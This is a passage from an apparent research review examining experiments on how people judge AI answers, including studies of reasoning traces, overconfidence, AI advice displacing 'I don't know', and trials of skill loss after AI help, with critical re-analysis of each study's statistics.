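Recchia's freelancers also gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not protect them from its mistakes. The difference may be that the experts' first scores came from knowledge of teaching, while many of the freelancers' first estimates were little better than guesses, so a conflict with the AI gave them little reason to suspect it was wrong. Withholding the AI's verdict may also help. In a fact-checking experiment in Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw the AI's evidence without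 its verdict did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

More time does not seem to be enough for people to catch a machine's mistakes. The freelancers had 20 minutes for each question. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people sometimes took much longer with AI help without becoming more accurate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that making people respond more slowly did not eliminate misses of rare targets. Time pressure may still do harm, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks competing for their attention. But neither Shi's nor Recchia's team randomly assigned people to different deadlines, so their results can't show how much an extra minute of checking helps.

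Some experts trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both rely on the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A warning to trust AI less might have helped the Greek teachers with the harsh marks, but it would probably have made these radiologists worse.

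## Experiments on explanations, reasoning traces and confidence

The Greek teachers and the radiologists would have done better if they could have told the AI's good outputs from its bad ones, and seeing its reasoning might have helped. AI companies present reasoning traces as a form of transparency. A reader who follows the steps might find the faulty one, but the steps might also make a wrong answer more convincing. An informative explanation raises people's d′, while one that is only persuasive makes them accept more right and wrong answers alike and leaves their d′ unchanged.

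### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little besides the explanation to judge an answer by. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

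Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the AI's answer. The second also saw the AI's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a short summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by a different model. The fifth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
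|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages. A second table in the paper gives slightly different rates, which change d′ by no more than 0.1.

The abstract calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and describes two-sided arguments as the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's results for traces do not support this. People who saw the trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. They gave the correct verdict 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw two-sided arguments, compared with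 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 42% among those who saw the trace and 41% among those who saw arguments for and against. The results for the one-sided argument fit the paper's abstract a little better, since people who read it accepted slightly more wrong answers, but they also accepted many more right ones.

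None of these differences is reliable. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The difference in d′ between the trace and the bare answer is only 0.4, and its margin of error would be about 0.5 even if every judgement were independent. The main text reports no significance tests. Traces might help people like these participants a lot or not at all, and the experiment gives little reason to rank traces below two-sided arguments. It does show that every group judged poorly, since even the wariest accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

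Only that group saw both sides, and its wariness could be useful where a missed error does great harm. But some of the objections its members read were very general. For one calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, the objection was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make a mistake in a later step. A person could make those mistakes on any such problem, and the objection identified none in the AI's working. Objections that general would not have led the hospital trustee to ask about the patients who died early.

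Other experiments match the abstract's description more closely. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal's team found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. In 2025 Kim's team found the same for explanations from large language models. However, people relied less on wrong answers when they also saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

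*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, then revise their answers after seeing a model's advice. The weight they gave the advice did not depend significantly on whether it came with a written justification or whether it was correct.

### Traces for people who can do some of the problems

Most of Palod's participants could not solve the problems, so they had little except an explanation to judge by. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people an AI to chat with and ten easier problems, which were logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. One group saw only the AI's final answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right 5 times out of 10 and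 predicted that seeing either the summary or the full trace would improve people's scores.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

People who saw reasoning summaries trusted the model slightly more than people who saw only answers, but their scores were no different. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. The group with summaries took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the other group, though they spent some of the extra time answering questions about the reasoning.

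People who saw the full trace solved fewer problems, with an effect size of about 0.5, but it isn't clear that the trace was the cause. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues had checked that both models did equally well on the ten problems, but the two may write differently and make different kinds of mistake. This group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. The button was meant to encourage people to think for themselves first, so one would expect it to help, but some people may have answered without pressing it.

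Fernandes and colleagues emphasise that people with the full trace overestimated their scores the most, by 2.4 problems compared with 1.7 for people who saw only answers. But the two groups' estimates of their own scores were equal (second row of the table), so the trace did not make people think more highly of their performance. The whole difference arose because people with the trace did worse and did not notice, which is a failure of monitoring.

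Seeing the full trace also made no clear difference to how well people could pick out their own mistakes. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one 59% of the time with the answer only or a summary, and 56% of the time with the full trace. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Each person answered only ten problems, too few for the researchers to calculate metacognitive efficiency, the measure that corrects for skill.

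Participants' comments suggest why the same trace can help one reader and hinder another. About a fifth of those who saw full traces worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. Around a third used the AI mainly as a source of answers, including one who "just followed exactly what it suggested". A tenth complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and some of these participants asked the AI for a shorter version.

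A trace may help people most when they cannot solve a problem themselves, and hinder them when they can. Palod's results are weak evidence for this. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 59% of verdicts were correct with the trace and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, 64% of verdicts were correct with the trace and 80% with the answer alone. The second group was small and self-selected, so this is only a hypothesis for a larger experiment to test.

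### Whether the model really followed the steps

Fernandes and colleagues warn that a model may not have computed its answer in the way its trace describes, even though the trace looks like a record of that process. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models reached correct answers through traces that made no sense to a reader, and in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

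How much it matters that a reasoning trace doesn't show how the AI reached its answer depends on what the reader wants from the trace. Suppose an AI recognises a geometry puzzle from its training data, recalls the answer and then writes out a valid proof. Anyone who can follow the proof can use it to check the answer, even though the AI didn't reach it that way. But the proof would mislead someone who wanted to know how the AI would do on an unfamiliar puzzle, because it suggests that the AI can work out such puzzles, which may not be true.

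The loose relation between trace and answer is a bigger problem for someone who is checking the AI's work. They might find a real fault in a trace whose answer is right, or find no fault in one whose answer is wrong. Checking is also harder because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the trace itself, and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

People do not seem to detect whether an explanation is genuine. In a 2024 experiment by Sharma's team, which Palod and colleagues review, people who saw only one kind of explanation found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones. Palod's participants did worse when asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 57% of the time for the actual trace and 83% of the time for the one-sided argument, which was written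 by a different model that had no part in producing the answer.

### Feeling that one understands

That sense of understanding was also a poor guide to whether the AI's answers were correct. When people felt that the trace had helped them, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they felt that it had not, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. The two sets of judgements involved different people and problems, so the feeling may not have caused the errors.

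In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand a familiar device such as a zip. They lower their estimate after trying to explain how it works, because they find gaps in their knowledge. Someone who reads an AI's explanation doesn't need to attempt their own.

Outside help can have a similar effect. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, and Fisher and Oppenheimer found in *Harder Than You Think* (2021) that outside assistance made people overconfident more generally. One explanation is that people lose track of which knowledge is their own and which is their helper's.

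Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Length is a natural cue with human experts, since somebody who knows little about a subject usually runs out of things to say. But length is a nearly worthless cue to the accuracy of an AI's answers, because an AI can write three paragraphs as easily as one.

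Fernandes and colleagues also suspect fluency. In their experiment, people who saw traces found the AI more interesting and enjoyable to use, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. But they did not vary enjoyment separately, so something else could explain the link, such as a generally positive view of how the session had gone. And if enjoyment did raise people's opinion of their own work, the groups with traces should have given clearly higher estimates, but they didn't.

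### What people think they scored

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, better-known study by some of the same researchers. They gave 246 people the 20 logic problems from the study by Jansen and colleagues, with ChatGPT on the same screen. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. Jansen's participants averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

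Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the overestimation to the AI. The first experiment seemed to support this, because the estimated bias in the statistical model was about twice as large for people with ChatGPT as for Jansen's participants. But the researchers then ran a second experiment with 452 people and their own comparison group, and offered everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

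| Second experiment | Problems solved (of 20) | People's own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of their scores by 3.5. People were badly calibrated with or without ChatGPT, and using it did not make their calibration worse. The claim that AI users overestimate themselves more than other people therefore depends on the first experiment, whose comparison group came from a study that other researchers had run several years earlier.

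Their ability to pick out their own mistakes was also about the same. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, people were more confident in the right one 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% of the time without it. Metacognitive sensitivity usually rises with skill, but people with ChatGPT got many more answers right and still seem to have been no better at telling which ones to trust, as one might expect if many were copying its answers. In the first experiment, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the questions and taking its answers without further inquiry.

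The first experiment also bears on whether people mistake the AI's ability for their own. Before starting, participants estimated that they would solve 11.6 of the problems without AI, and they gave the same estimate afterwards. It was probably too high, given how Jansen's participants did, but 40 minutes of good results with ChatGPT hadn't raised it. Koch's theory that people's opinion of themselves rises with what they produce fits the participants' estimates of the joint score, but not their estimates of what they could do alone. Months of working with an AI might have a different effect, particularly on people who never have to consider how well they would do without it.

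In both experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20, which account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Participants also rated their own understanding, so those who overestimated their scores may have overestimated their technical knowledge too. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that AI literacy "might be very technical" and of little help in working with AI productively.

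A questionnaire about metacognition did no better in the later experiment on traces. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18). An employer would learn little about how well people judge AI output by asking them whether they are careful.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

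Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, or System 1, and slow deliberation, or System 2. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose that AI has become a System 3, which works outside the brain and can support or replace the other two. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding their own intuition and deliberation.

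They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems adapted from the test that includes the bat-and-ball problem. They secretly controlled whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment for right answers nor time pressure removed the effect. Many of these errors were probably like Ruth's, since most people can solve such problems if they try. It is less clear that explaining them requires a third system, because they can also be described as automation bias.

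In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people would admit that they had no idea, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Shaw and Nave had recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would admit this. Participants answered six questions about films and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI for advice or, in the last experiment, saw its advice automatically.

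| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% |

In July 2026, Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three results are correct and are for people with no money at stake, but they describe different groups. The fall in "I don't know" answers comes from experiment 1b, the fall in accuracy is an average of several experiments, and the rise in confidence comes from experiment 2, where far fewer people had said "I don't know" in the first place.

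The fall in accuracy also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They asked about details too minor for people to have written much about online, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, so that an AI would invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. From experiment 1b onwards, participants who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. The result therefore shows what happens when people follow bad advice, but doesn't estimate how AI usually affects accuracy.

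Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this design rules out the possibility that people were sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that the advice was wrong. Their average confidence of 76% may have been a fair guess about AI in general, applied to six very atypical questions. Suppose an AI is right on three-quarters of all film questions, and a person who knows this puts 75% confidence in each of its answers. That person is perfectly calibrated over all film questions, but will look overconfident by 75 points if tested only on the questions the AI gets wrong.

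The same caution applies to the experiment on traces, where the researchers picked problems that the AI got wrong half the time. It does not apply to the comparison of people with and without ChatGPT, because the researchers took those 20 problems from Jansen's study instead of choosing them for the AI's mistakes.

A stronger sign of trouble is that people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Without AI or money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct, and with AI only 9.2% were. If the two groups were equally knowledgeable, at least 18 in every 100 answers were wrong with AI but would have been right without it. Some people may have only faintly remembered the film and reasonably preferred what looked like a better source. They may also have thought the researchers wanted them to use the AI tool because it was next to each question.

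Money changed this behaviour a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". In experiment 3, where a reminder appeared with every question, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. They also got 16% right instead of 11%, and said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had affected people's willingness to use their judgement but not their capacity to do so. The data fit this conclusion, but none of the experiments tested the same people again without the AI.

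Under these rules, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. People without AI came close to breaking even, with 27% of answers right and 32% wrong, an average loss of 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost about 36 cents. Access to AI did not weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know" in any of the three experiments, although the researchers had predicted it would. Payment made both groups slightly more cautious by about the same amount, but without payment, people with AI hardly ever declined to answer.

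## Trials that give people AI help and then take it away

Researchers can take the AI away and test people again to find out whether they have lost an ability or, as Marcoccia and colleagues concluded, are only less willing to use it. Several teams have now run such trials, usually by having one group work with an AI while another does the same work alone, then testing everyone without AI.

If the AI group scores lower once the AI is taken away, it hasn't necessarily lost skill, because the other group has been practising without AI in the meantime. Suppose both groups start at 50 out of 100, and the AI group rises to 60 while the other rises to 70. The AI group ends 10 points behind even though it improved. Researchers need a test at the start to tell slower learning from lost skill.

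Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran such a trial with 124 people, who had to put six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two groups could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged, with one group giving up a larger fraction than the other, and a third group had no help. Then everyone worked alone again.

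The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. The clearest drawback of cheap help was that people worked more slowly afterwards. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

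### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of trials, three short experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems that started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

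| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | d | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first result has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, because people who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from the AI. If the two groups were alike at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have been excluded had they worked alone. If those 44 solved 10% of the test problems, the other 141 must have solved about 72%, almost the same as the comparison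 group's 74%. The flaw could therefore explain nearly the whole gap between the groups.

The second experiment fixed this with three easy problems that everyone did alone before the AI was available. The researchers used the results to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked examples and later took it away, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

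Fan's review gives an effect of about 0.42 for the whole series, which matches the result of the third and smallest experiment. The second experiment had more than three times as many people and found an effect half that size, so its estimate is more reliable, at least for fractions.

One explanation for the result is that the comparison group had more practice. In the second experiment, its members worked through 11 problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems repeated a practice problem that they had already attempted themselves. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes.

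The other explanation is that people made less effort. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that quick answers from an AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. With no money at stake, people who had just lost a helpful tool may also have seen little reason to try.

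Effort is a more likely explanation for the third experiment, since ten minutes of practice is unlikely to make anyone a much better reader. This experiment also comes closest to testing how well people judge reasoning. In one practice question, a research team argues from the chemistry of old bones that a region had taken up maize farming. A second text objects that eating sea fish could leave the same traces, and that the team skipped the tests that would tell the two apart. People had to choose how the critics would describe the team's conclusion. That takes careful reading, but the second text supplies the objection, whereas someone reviewing an AI's work usually has to come up with it themselves.

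### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Most said they had mainly asked for answers.

| Group | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change from pretest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
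| Never had the AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show whether asking for answers does the damage or whether asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than people who never had it, even though both groups solved the problems themselves. The AI can't have caused that difference, so the people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less motivated.

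The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three one-step problems, and people who can all solve 1/2 ÷ 1/4 may differ considerably on longer problems. The easy pretest also makes the last column harder to interpret. Two of the three test problems took more than one step, so people whose scores stayed the same had probably improved. The answer-seekers' scores could have fallen by 11 points because they gained little from the practice, even if they lost no skill.

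Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their puzzles. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of times they asked made no difference. These people also chose for themselves how long to think and how often to ask. Fan points out that this problem affects the whole field, because researchers can assign people a tool but not an amount of thinking.

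These trials can at least push people towards one way of working. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints but withheld the answers.

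Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with textbooks but scored 17% lower on the exam that followed. Students with the hints solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and scored about the same on the exam. These are relative differences. If the textbook group had solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the exam, students with the ordinary chatbot would have solved 59 and scored 50, and students with the hints would have solved 91 and scored about 60.

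Because the researchers decided who got which chatbot, the students' own habits can't explain the difference. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, although a trial that detects no loss can't rule out a small one. But students who more than doubled their practice scores learned no more than students with a textbook. Practice scores alone would have led a teacher to think both chatbots had worked.

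### Learning a new programming tool

Most of these tests asked people to produce answers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) focused more on whether people could still supervise an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most with several years' experience, learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

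Afterwards, all the programmers took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because people can easily look up exact commands. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, an effect size of 0.74. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

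The gap was widest on finding errors and narrowest on reading code. This result is exploratory and comes from a small trial. A plausible explanation is that everyone had code to read, but the programmers without AI got more practice at working out why it failed. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to understand it better before they could go on.

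This is the best evidence in these trials that people who do less of the work themselves also become worse at checking it. It is evidence of never-skilling, as in Ines's case, because the programmers, however experienced, were beginners with Trio. The trial can't show what would happen to someone who already knew Trio well.

Here too, scores varied with how people used the AI. Seven programmers asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. With groups this small, one or two able people could produce such differences.

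In one of Shen and Tamkin's four pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to a different recruitment website and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, a trial's two groups could differ less in their AI use than they appear to, which would hide part of any effect.

### A trial in which students learned more with AI

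In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite of what Shen and Tamkin found. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI and came back about a week later for another test and essay.

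Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test. A week later they were 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, although this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during the first test, and without those students the effect on that test falls to 0.15 standard deviations. The later result may be more trustworthy because nobody broke the rules in the second session.

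The trials also gave people different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and rewarded right answers with lottery tickets. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Liu and colleagues told people that their pay did not depend on their answers. People who want to learn may use an AI to explain things, while people who want to finish may have it do the work, but none of the trials varied the instructions to test this.

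The Middlebury students also had a fixed amount of time, and with AI they spent less of it on writing and more on reading and searching. In ordinary life, a student who finishes an essay early might stop studying. The trial shows how much students learned in a given half hour, but it gives little evidence of how long they would have studied if they could have left.

Among the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9%, probably about half a dozen people, had it do the work. Graders rated the essays this smaller group wrote with AI 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without it. A week later, when the group wrote without AI, the advantage had disappeared.

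Harmful results are not typical of the field, though they are better known. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI, although many used systems adapted for teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments, including the one in Turkey, that steered people towards different ways of using the same AI. In four, people learned more when the researchers steered them away from having the AI do the work.

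A week is a short delay, and the trial with a longer one had a worse result. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, assigned 120 university students to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The students who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for those who hadn't, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster But There's a Catch*. The two trials differed in more than the delay, so this result doesn't show that the gains at Middlebury would have turned into losses a month later.

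### A month of judging the news

Unlike these trials, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could tell good information from bad over time, in three sessions across four weeks. In each session, people saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, and judged them alone. They then discussed the same four with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new headlines without the AI. The analysis covers the 67 of 105 recruits who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

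With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the researchers had removed the news items that the AI got wrong. But accuracy on new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Accuracy on fake news dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed.

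People accepted more fake news without getting better at recognising real news, which looks like a fall in their ability to tell the two apart. If they had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more real items too. Someone who expects AI to weaken judgement would predict such a fall.

But the study had no comparison group, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People who judged headlines for a month without an AI might have declined just as much, either because they grew bored by the third session and stopped looking closely at the pictures or because the later fakes were harder to spot.

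People also judged four items at the start of every session, before the AI appeared. These judgements are a better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since people last used the AI. Accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2, so the difference could be due to chance. So people do not seem to have learned much from the AI, but it is unclear whether they lost a lasting skill.

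Participants also agreed with the AI more often in the conversations over the weeks. The larger fall at the end of the sessions could mean that people become less careful just after using an AI. If so, the problem is closer to Ruth's than to Tom's, because they still had the skill but were not using it. Reviewers who switch between AI-checked and unchecked work all day would then be at risk, even if their skills were intact each morning.

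Rani and colleagues also found that when the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation and better on new fakes afterwards. That fits the distinction between performance and learning, but the researchers compared 21 kinds of conversational move with accuracy at several stages, so a few such links would appear by chance.

### What people thought they had learned

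Rani and colleagues asked people at the start and end of the month whether the AI had taught them to recognise false information. They describe 18 of the 67 people as initially sceptical but later convinced that it had, and another 12 as positive throughout. One person who first said the AI had taught them nothing later praised it for showing them how to compare sources.

The paper concludes that the 18 felt they had improved while they were getting worse. But the decline it reports is an average for the whole sample, and these 18 may have done better or worse than the others. The paper also categorises participants loosely, quoting the same person, with the same words, both as a growing sceptic and as someone who was becoming dependent on the AI. A safer conclusion is that nearly half the participants believed they had learned something, while the group as a whole showed no improvement.

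People in other trials judged themselves more accurately. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who worked without AI rated their own learning higher than those who used it did, and they had in fact learned more. Some who had used AI wrote that they felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. The programmers assessed themselves after the quiz, which had probably shown them what they didn't know. People judging headlines get no such signal, because a convincing fake looks just like real news.

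Taking a test had the same effect on the students at Middlebury. Before the first test, students with and without AI rated their knowledge almost equally, although the AI group went on to score higher. After the second test, students who had been allowed AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9. Students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. Both groups thought they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, when the real average was 51%. So AI did not make these students overconfident, and an unaided test seems to have helped them see how much AI had raised their scores.

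People's results with an AI can overstate how well they will do alone. Wu and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy during the middle phase of the puzzles to predict their later unaided performance. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A manager who promoted programmers based on their AI-assisted work would likewise overestimate how well they work alone, and the programmers might overestimate themselves too.

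### Too short to catch a skill fading

These trials mostly show what happens when people use AI while learning something new. The programmers were learning Trio, the Turkish students were learning maths and the Middlebury students were learning about topics they hardly knew. Liu's participants had learned fractions years before, and most adults have some practice at judging news. But fifteen minutes or a month is very little time for an old skill to fade.

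By a rough calculation, if judgement faded at the rate Tatel found for accuracy in physical skills, about 0.08 standard deviations a month, a one-month trial would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. After six months the expected loss would be 0.48 standard deviations, and about 70 people in each group would be enough. People who still did part of the work themselves would probably lose less, so the trial would have to be longer or larger. None of the trials described here had one group of experts use AI for six months while a comparable group worked without it.

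Contractor and Reyes cite one study that included experienced professionals. Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant, and senior lawyers later drafted better on their own, while junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the AI's drafts. This is encouraging for people in Tom's position, but better drafting skills may or may not make a lawyer better at finding flaws in an AI's draft.

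## Records from pilots, endoscopists, accountants and programmers

The patent lawyers used their drafting assistant for three months. Airline pilots have worked with automation for most of their careers, so they are a better group for studying whether an old skill fades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route that the crew enters in advance. They still flew about 600 hours a year, so they had given up only the tasks that the automation does.

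The researchers first tested how well the pilots could fly by hand. In the hardest condition, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised this, but most still flew accurately. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 5 times in 48, compared with once in 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but largely intact.

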